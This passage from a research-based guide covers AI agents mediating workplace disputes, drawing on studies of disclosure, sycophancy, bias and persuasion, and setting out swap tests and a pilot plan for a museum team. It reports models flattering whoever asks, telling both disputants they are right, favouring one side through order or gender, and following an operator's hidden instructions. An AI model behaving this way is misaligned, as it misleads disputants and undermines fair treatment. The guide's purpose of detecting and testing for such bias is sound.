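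Several of the signs appear only after the harm is done. Some can appear earlier if any member is allowed to show the others what the agent wrote to her. Sending members conflicting private messages then risks discovery, and members can still keep what they told the agent private.

### People tell a computer more

People may confide in an agent more readily than in a person. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which an animated character conducted health-screening interviews. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the character, and others that a person in another room was watching and choosing its replies. In both groups, a person controlled the character in some interviews and a computer did in the rest.

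Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of revealing things about themselves and made less effort to give a good impression. Whether a person was actually listening made no difference to either. The analysis covered 154 of the 239 people recruited and excluded those who later named the wrong controller, so the results apply only to people who believed what they were told about who controlled the computer. USC, the researchers' university, reports that people were also more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing.

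This could help Priya, who might tell an agent, but not a manager, that she is afraid of Tom. But people opened up because of what they believed, even when the belief was false. An employer who reads the transcripts could therefore learn things that employees would never say in an interview. The participants in 2014 had no job at stake, however, and employees who suspect monitoring may be more careful.

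The agent should begin every private conversation by telling the member who can read it, including the vendor's staff, and should ask only for information it needs to mediate the dispute. Members may then reveal less, but they will know what they are risking.

### A chatbot that agrees with whoever is typing

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to. In a quarrel, this makes the model partial to whoever is asking, even if nobody is trying to manipulate anyone. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight language models with human advisers on about 3,000 personal questions. The models accepted the asker's framing of the problem in 90% of answers, and the humans in 60%. If Tom asks how to approach his "difficult coworker" Marta, a sycophantic answer assumes that she is difficult.

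*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how such answers affect people in two experiments with 1,604 participants. The final version, published in *Science* in March (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what that person had done. In the remaining experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table compares people who received approval with those who received disapproval.

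| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict (804 people) | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to an AI or a human (801 people) | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict (800 people) | +25% | −10% |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

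These figures don't show how much harm flattery does compared with a balanced answer, because no group got one. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The disapproving replies may have caused part of the gap by making people more contrite than they would otherwise have been. In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The effect on willingness to repair was also smallest there, at about half a point on a seven-point scale, although it came from a single conversation.

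Participants called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one, and approval had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective. A reputation for neutrality could therefore make a mediator's flattery more harmful. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect, so an AI label is not enough protection.

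People also rated the approving replies higher and were more willing to come back for advice, so a vendor that uses user ratings to improve its agent may make it more sycophantic. Tom can check whether the answer mentions how Marta might see the matter. If it doesn't, that is a warning sign, because the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

### Telling both sides they are right

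*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, November 2026) reported how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek judged 1,000 conflicts from the same forum. Each chatbot read each conflict once from each side, in separate conversations, and the researchers counted how often it told both people they were not at fault.

DeepSeek did this in 43% of conflicts on its consumer website, but in 82% when the researchers used its API, the connection through which developers build a model into their own software. ChatGPT's rate was 24 percentage points higher on the website than through the API. An employer's agent can therefore behave quite differently from the chatbot of the same name on Tom's phone. The models had to choose between two labels, so a model that judged neither person to be much at fault had to clear both. That makes the rates less alarming,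 but it doesn't explain why they differ between the website and the API.

Memory may make the problem worse. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models often agree more with users when they have a record of earlier conversations. An agent that remembers its private conversations could come to favour the member who talks to it most.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models take a more agreeable or less definite position when they answer the person involved than when they evaluate the same account independently. One possible remedy is to have one model assess the account without being told who is asking, and another write the reply to Tom. Neither model would have the facts Tom left out, however, so the agent would still need to hear from Marta.

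People start asking chatbots about quarrels at a young age. Almost a third of American teenagers use AI for "serious conversations", according to Stanford (2026). Myra Cheng, the lead researcher, worries that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations.

### Grievances written with a chatbot

Employees also take workplace disputes to chatbots. In Campbell (2026), *AI is now every employee's secret HR adviser*, the advisory firm Peninsula New Zealand describes employees who ask AI about performance management, restructuring and dismissals before they approach a manager. The firm doesn't say how many employees do this, and it makes its money by advising employers on such matters. Most of the European business leaders in Colletta's report had noticed more AI-assisted complaints, but they were also giving the employer's side. Neither source shows that the complaints were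 unfounded.

This use of AI can help an employee who writes poorly or can't afford a lawyer to produce a clear complaint, and employers have their own tools for answering it. But if Tom and Marta each consult a chatbot and hear that they are right, they may arrive at the mediation seeing less reason to compromise. An employer can't prevent this by configuring its own chatbot well. In a Qualtrics survey that Campbell cites, just 12% of New Zealand employees said they used only the AI tools their company provides.

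Tom could get more useful help by asking the chatbot to write the best case Marta could make. He could also ask what information it would need before deciding between them.

### Bias between disputants

When both sides put their case to the same model, it has no single user to please, but it may still favour one side for reasons unrelated to the dispute.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave 20 versions of language models 15 difficult court cases on which appeal judges had disagreed. The models read AI-written arguments for both parties and chose a winner. The researchers then swapped the order of the parties. In separate trials, they let a model decide without arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result, with or without showing it its first answer.

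| Model | Winner changed with the order | Answer changed, first answer hidden | Answer changed, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek (reasoning version) | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 58% | 82% | 77% |

A model that chose at random would change the winner half the time, so much of the first column may reflect unstable answers instead of favouritism. According to the published significance tests, seven of the 20 versions leaned consistently one way, two towards the party that came first and five towards the party that came second. (Suttle and Lillis count an eighth, a Gemini model, but its published figures show no lean.) The effect of hearing the complainant first is therefore hard to predict without testing the specific model.

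Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer much more often when an objection followed that answer, as in a conversation. With a model like this, a disputant who keeps arguing in private could get the agent to change its position. The agent should therefore revise its proposals only when both disputants can see the objection and reply.

Gender can also affect models' judgements. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, asked models from six families whether single sentences described something fair. The models judged sentences about men fair less often and sentences about non-binary people fair more often. They also judged sentences that addressed someone as "you" fair less often than sentences in the third person. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) found that models explain the same misconduct differently depending on the gender of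 the person who committed it.

Eight of the ten models in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) showed a gender difference in at least one of two studies. The pattern varied greatly between models, so a correction that works for one could make another more biased.

Language models can treat people differently because of their dialect, even if nobody mentions their background. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English, and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials.

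A speaker's status and the number of people who agree can also influence a model. The models in *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) weighed identical content differently depending on its supposed source. The more capable ones resisted a majority but yielded to a unanimous group. In a team of three, two colleagues who agree form a unanimous group against the third. If Tom and Marta both blame Priya, the agent may side with them instead of mediating impartially.

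Replacing names with neutral labels before the model reads an account removes some of these cues, but not a person's writing style or a mention of her pregnancy. Most of these tests also had the model give a verdict, which a mediator shouldn't do. Members would find bias harder to spot in a mediator's questions than in a verdict.

### How persuasive a model can be

A partial agent does more harm if it is good at changing people's minds. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a short conversation with a language model, which argued for the truth, reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. A 2026 experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, cited by Cheng and colleagues, found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

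It is less clear whether personal information makes a model more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues gave the model basic facts about its opponent in a debate, such as age and political leaning. With those facts, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that political messages tailored to the reader did no better than general ones. Neither experiment tested the more useful information a mediator has, such as what each person would settle for and what they are afraid of.

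Models can also be persuaded. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, the result depended partly on which AI had written each side's arguments, and GPT-5.1's arguments were the most successful. If a team's agent responds to arguments in the same way, the disputant with the better chatbot has an advantage, regardless of the facts of the dispute.

### Human mediators are partial too

Human mediators like some people better than others, and many have an interest in the result. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the human mediators earned a bonus only if the disputants agreed, which gave them a reason to press for a settlement. A mediator from the personnel department works for the employer. It would be unfair to reject an agent for not being perfectly neutral when the alternative is a manager who is friends with one of the disputants.

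But an agent's partiality can reach many more people. Suppose one agent handles 10,000 disputes between employees and employers, and a small change to its instructions raises the share that end in the employer's favour from 50% to 52%. That changes the result of 200 disputes. Someone who saw only 100 of the cases couldn't detect the change, because chance typically moves the share by about 5 percentage points in a sample of that size. With all 10,000 cases, chance moves it by only about half a point, so the change would be clear, but usually only the vendor has all the records.

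Human mediators also have different prejudices, which partly cancel out over many disputes, whereas copies of one model share the same bias. A human mediator asked by a manager to put pressure on Marta knows about the request and may refuse or warn her. If the manager gives an agent a hidden instruction instead, there may be no one to object.

Central control can also help reduce bias. Anyone with access to an agent can test it by giving it the same dispute twice with the names exchanged, which wouldn't work with a person who remembers the first version. If the test reveals a bias, the vendor can correct it for every group at once. Groups can rely on this only if the vendor lets outsiders run such tests and publish the results.

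### An agent that takes a side openly

Partiality does less damage when everyone knows about it, as they do with a lawyer. In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) built an agent that speaks for an absent group. Three Chinese students in Japan first discussed how to prevent conflicts between Chinese and Japanese residents of an international dormitory. The agent then presented their views to small groups of Japanese students working on the same problem.

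The agent's instructions forbade it to endorse a proposal that contradicted what the Chinese students had said. It also had to say when it was inferring something beyond their discussion, and to distinguish views that the group shared from those of one member. Two of the Chinese students later checked all 30 of its messages against their views, but by then it was too late to correct any errors for the Japanese students who had read them.

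Nine Japanese students used the agent, and eight read a document with the same information. On seven-point scales, anxiety about dealing with Chinese students fell by 1.17 points with the agent and 0.34 with the document. Students' ratings of how well they understood the Chinese students' perspective rose by 1.52 points with the agent and 0.82 with the document. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, and with 17 people only a very large difference could have reached significance. Attitudes improved in both groups, so a well-written document may provide much of the benefit. Hata and colleagues also found that the agent made it hard to see the individuals behind the group, and that there was a risk people would let it imagine the other side's view for them.

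A team could use the same idea when someone is away. If Priya is on leave while Tom and Marta decide which chapter to cut, an agent could present her view in statements she has approved, and tell them whenever it has to guess. Tom and Marta would know that the agent speaks for her. A different agent or a person should mediate.

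## Testing a mediator before and during use

An agent that worked well with strangers in an experiment may still do badly with a particular team, so whoever installs one should test it, starting where mistakes do no harm and moving towards real work.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted and simulated groups | Obvious faults, such as talking too much or repeating a secret | How people will react |
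| Volunteers with an invented dispute | Confusing messages and annoying timing | Whether colleagues with a shared past would trust it |
| Real teams, with and without the agent | Large changes in everyday work | Small effects, and harm that takes longer than the trial |
| Continued monitoring | Slow changes, and faults that arrive with a software update | What would have happened without the agent |

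Before the first real team starts the trial, its members should agree on which signs would lead them to end it, because once everyone has put work into it, they can easily find reasons to continue.

### Rehearsing without a team

A rehearsal can start with about 20 short scripts for which the right response is clear. In one, everybody agrees and the agent should stay quiet. In another, Tom tells the agent something in private, and the agent should not reveal it when Marta asks what he said. In a third, someone reports harassment, which the agent should pass to a person. The tester should run each script many times because a language model's answers vary from run to run, and an agent that reveals what Tom said once in 20 runs isn't ready for use.

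The tester can also replay old conversations, with the writers' permission, and mark where the agent would have spoken. This is a good way to check whether the agent speaks too often, since *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) found that language models intervene in online discussions significantly more readily than people do. But a replay can't show how people would respond to the agent.

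Simulated members do respond, though not always as people would. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, rebuilt the city-choice experiment of Alsobay and colleagues with a language model playing all five members of each group. The facilitator's effect depended on which model played them:

| Who played the members | Effect of the facilitator on facts mentioned |
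|---|---|
| People | +2.9 |
| Qwen | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +1.0 |
| Mistral | −1.8 |

A designer who rehearsed only with Mistral would have concluded that the facilitator did harm. With Sonnet, the groups mentioned 27.2 of the 30 facts even without a facilitator, so there was little left to improve. People often keep what they know to themselves, and these simulated colleagues hardly did. (Qwen's shortfall could be due to chance.)

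A vendor's claim that its simulation matches results from real people can be weak. Shao and colleagues also checked GPT-4's predictions for an archive of survey experiments. The predictions came close enough to the human results to pass a standard test in 58 of 156 comparisons. In 42 of those 58, a forecast of no effect would also have passed, because people had hardly reacted. A buyer should ask whether the simulation also predicted cases in which people did react.

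### From volunteers to real teams

Volunteers can act out an invented dispute, as the sellers in Hale and Gratch's refund experiment did. They can say which messages confused them and when the agent got in the way. However, they have no promotion or friendship at stake.

An agent can also score better in tests than it does with the people who use it. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its own rulebook for facilitating, based on conversations in groups of three. An AI judge then compared the rulebook's choices with those of hand-written instructions at 736 moments from conversations the model had not learned from. It preferred the rulebook's choice 61% of the time, with ties counted as half.

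Next, 154 new groups talked with the new facilitator. They reported less friction than the earlier groups had with the hand-written instructions (1.42 against 1.60 on a five-point scale), and the facilitator wrote 29% fewer words. But people did not rate it more highly, and groups reached a valid agreement in a negotiation task 77% of the time instead of 85%, though this difference could be chance. Liu and colleagues point out that their judge scored each moment separately, so it could score silence well every time without measuring how people feel about an agent that stays silent for most of a meeting.

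The two sets of groups took part in separate studies, and the later participants expected less of an AI facilitator from the start, so something other than the agent may have reduced friction. A firm that compares March without an agent to April with one has the same problem, because April may have had easier deadlines.

Drawing lots to decide which half of the teams starts with the agent and which half without it, then swapping them, solves much of this. A team that has learned to announce changes may keep doing so after the agent is gone, which makes the agent look less useful than it was. Leaving a week between the two periods and ignoring that week's data helps a little.

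### Four things to measure separately

Parisi and colleagues argue that evaluators should keep outcomes, decisions, participation and perceptions apart. For Priya's team, that could mean the following:

| Measure | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| What the group achieves | Are reports on time, with fewer corrections from the client? | Delivery dates and the client's comments |
| What it decides | Whose chapters get cut, and whose proposals survive? | Successive versions of the outline |
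| How members take part | Who writes, who gets answers and who has gone quiet? | The channel, compared with each person's own earlier level |
| How they feel about it | Do they feel heard, and would they keep the agent? | Private answers to someone outside the team |

These outcomes can change independently. In the study by Córdova and colleagues, facilitators helped more groups pick the right candidate, but the words were divided among members about as unequally as in groups without a facilitator. In the charity experiment, researchers who measured only agreement would have missed the shift in money.

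Satisfaction is the easiest of the four to collect, but it can be badly misleading on its own. Suppose Tom and Marta each give the agent 5 out of 5 and Priya gives it 3. The average is a high 4.3, even though Priya's messages have fallen from 20 a week to six and the last three cuts were all to her chapters. If she stops answering the survey, the average rises to 5. Whoever runs the survey should look at the lowest score and the missing answers before the average. Early enthusiasm may also fade, and Parisi and colleagues suspect that novelty explains part of their participants' preference.

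Some effects take weeks to appear, so after two or three months someone outside the team can ask each member whether they would admit a mistake to the others and whether they would choose to work with them again. Someone should also log complaints, though a drop in their number may mean that people have given up complaining. If a member starts sending far fewer messages, a person should ask her about it privately. She may have been on leave, or may have decided that the channel is no longer safe.

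### How many teams a trial needs

When each group works both with and without the agent, Parisi and colleagues calculate the number of groups needed, *G*, as

G = (z for significance + z for power)² / d²

Here *d* is the effect size, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across groups. The first *z* depends on the risk of a false alarm that the researchers accept. The second depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real effect, and is 0.84 for the usual power of 80%.

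Their first experiment involved three comparisons between models, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, which gives a *z* of 2.39. To detect an effect of 0.35, they needed

(2.39 + 0.84)² / 0.35² ≈ 85.5, or 86 groups

The second experiment had two comparisons, so the significance threshold was 0.05/2 and the critical *z* was 2.24. Detecting an effect of 0.19 required 264 groups. The researchers excluded any group that lost a member, which left 68 groups in the first experiment and 225 in the second. With those numbers, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were about 0.39 and 0.21.

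Now suppose Priya's firm has 12 teams and observes each one with and without the agent. With one comparison at the 5% level, the first *z* is 1.96, and the formula gives

d = (1.96 + 0.84) / √12 ≈ 0.8

The exact figure is closer to 0.9 because the formula is slightly optimistic for so few teams. If the change in unanswered questions per week has a standard deviation of 5 across teams, the firm can detect an average change of about four questions but will probably miss a change of two. Finding no significant difference would not show that the agent is useless or harmless.

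Switching the agent on and off several times in each team makes the trial more sensitive. Four pairs of weeks instead of one would halve the random variation, if all of it came from differences between weeks. The firm could then detect a change of about two questions. The gain is smaller if teams respond differently to the agent.

The firm can also learn a lot without comparing averages. One leaked confidence shows that the agent leaks. The firm can use the agent's log to count how often anyone answered it, and members' corrections to learn what it tends to get wrong. If a reader checks 300 randomly chosen summaries and finds no serious distortion, the true rate of serious distortion is probably below 1%. Interviews with people who switched the agent off may be the most useful data, since those people can explain things that counts would not show.

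### Checking for partiality

A swap test can be run without teams. It gives the agent the same dispute twice, with the names exchanged the second time. Another version keeps the names but changes whose account comes first. The agent should ask the same side to give way each time, regardless of the names or the order of the accounts.

Some answers will change for no good reason, so the test needs a baseline. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models on decisions such as whom to interview or whether to approve a loan. About 5% of decisions changed when only punctuation or a single synonym was altered. Swapping names and other demographic details changed 2.2%, which is no more than this baseline. Altering the prestige of a source changed 5.8% on average, but 22.6% in finance. A tester should therefore also exchange job titles, for example by attributing the director's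 complaint to the assistant.

The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. Suppose that swapping the names "Tom" and "Marta" in 100 disputes changes whom the agent asks to give way in 12 of them. The agent is unstable if six of these changes favour each name, but biased if 11 of them favour Tom.

A mediator can also favor one side through its tone, even if it never gives a verdict. *Harsher on Male?* measures this kind of bias with 1,298 conflict stories, each written in two versions that differ in the wrongdoer's gender. Another model counted the punitive words, expressions of empathy and blame in each reply. In intimate relationships, replies placed all the blame on male wrongdoers about 23 percentage points more often than on female ones. In public conflicts, which included workplace bullying, the gap was about 6 points. A similar test of a mediator could count the questions,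 sympathetic remarks and requests for concessions that each disputant gets. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-4o facilitator addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, so such a test would have plenty of messages to compare.

To check the agent's summaries, two people from outside the team read a transcript and list each member's main points before looking at the agent's summary. If the summary contains nine of one member's ten points but only four of another's ten, it is slanted even if every sentence is true. The outsiders should also note whose wording it uses and whether it turns a suggestion into a promise. Members have to agree to this beforehand, because outsiders will be reading what they wrote.

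An AI could do the comparing more cheaply, but it needs its own swap test. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight AI judges compared pairs of chatbot replies that contained advertising. When the researchers reversed the order of the replies, the judges gave inconsistent answers 31% of the time on average, and even the best one did so 24% of the time. An AI auditor should therefore see each pair in both orders, and a person should read the cases where its answers differ.

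### What the published benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Those for mediating agents mostly use simulated disputants, and their usual measure of success is agreement. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, built 40 scenarios from real public conflicts and kept only those that simulated parties failed to settle three times in a row on their own. The main score is the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes:

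consensus gain = (agreement with mediator − agreement without) / (1 − agreement without)

If agreement is 0.4 without a mediator and 0.6 with one, the gain is 0.2 / 0.6, or 33%. The best of eight models averaged 34%. All eight were small or openly available, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

The most relevant result for an employer is that the average gain was 41% for disputes over transactions but only 17% for disputes inside organisations, the lowest of the eight kinds. Success with refund disputes is therefore weak evidence that an agent can help colleagues. Prompt intervention didn't guarantee success, since one of the two models that responded fastest when agreement fell had the lowest gain of all.

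Agreement can also be a misleading target. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, reconstructed 972 Chinese mediation cases from published books and found what they call "short-cut resolution", in which the mediating agent ended the conversation with a superficial agreement before dealing with everyone's claims, and the AI judge accepted it. They therefore added a score for how far each party's attitude had moved, which exposed such cases.

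Detecting when a conflict begins remains difficult. *CC-Mediation* (2026) contains 1,661 dialogues between people from different cultures, and models identified the turn where the conflict began less than 33% of the time. They relied too much on a message's position in the conversation.

Changing the scoring method can reverse a ranking of mediators. Li and colleagues tested six open models on Reddit quarrels, first with an AI judge and then with simulated users. The two rankings were nearly opposite, and the model the judge scored lowest improved the simulated users' behaviour the most.

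Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out satisfaction, fairness, trust and emotional repair. Chen and colleagues' AgentMediation reports satisfaction, but the ratings come from the simulated parties. None of these benchmarks follows real colleagues after the conversation ends, or tests what happens when the employer controls the agent. They are most useful for ruling out weak models before a firm runs its own trial.

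### A pilot plan for a team of eight

Eight people plan exhibitions at a museum. They often miss late changes to the floor plan, and two of them do most of the talking. They want an agent that lists changes and open questions in their channel and writes a summary when someone asks. It won't hold private conversations or mediate disputes. Ines, who works in another department and has no say over anyone's job, runs the trial.

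| Weeks | What happens | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Ines runs 20 scripts ten times each, and 50 swap tests | No personal detail in any summary, and no consistent lean to one side |
| 3 | Six volunteers from other departments plan an invented exhibition with the agent | All six can say what it reads and how to switch it off |
| 4–5 | The team votes in secret, then works without the agent while Ines collects baseline figures | All eight vote yes |
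| 6–13 | In each pair of weeks, a coin toss decides which week has the agent | No stopping rule applies |
| 14 | Ines interviews everyone, shows them the results and holds a second secret vote | All eight want to keep it |
| 26 | If they kept it, Ines repeats the interviews and swap tests | The team votes again |

Each week, Ines records how many floor-plan changes somebody missed, whose proposals the team adopted, how many messages each person wrote and how many of those were answered, and whether each person felt able to object. Two outsiders check ten summaries a month against the transcripts.

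The agent goes off at once, and the trial ends, if:

- a manager uses its records to assess someone
- it handles a report of harassment itself instead of passing it to a person
- any member withdraws consent, without having to give a reason.

The agent goes off until Ines has found the cause if:

- someone's messages fall below half their baseline for two weeks in which the agent was on, and leave or a lighter workload doesn't explain it
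- members or outsiders find two serious errors in its summaries within a week
- the vendor changes the model, in which case Ines repeats the scripts and swap tests first.

If the team misses as many changes with the agent as without it, Ines recommends dropping it, even if people like it a lot. One member can then keep the list of changes by hand.
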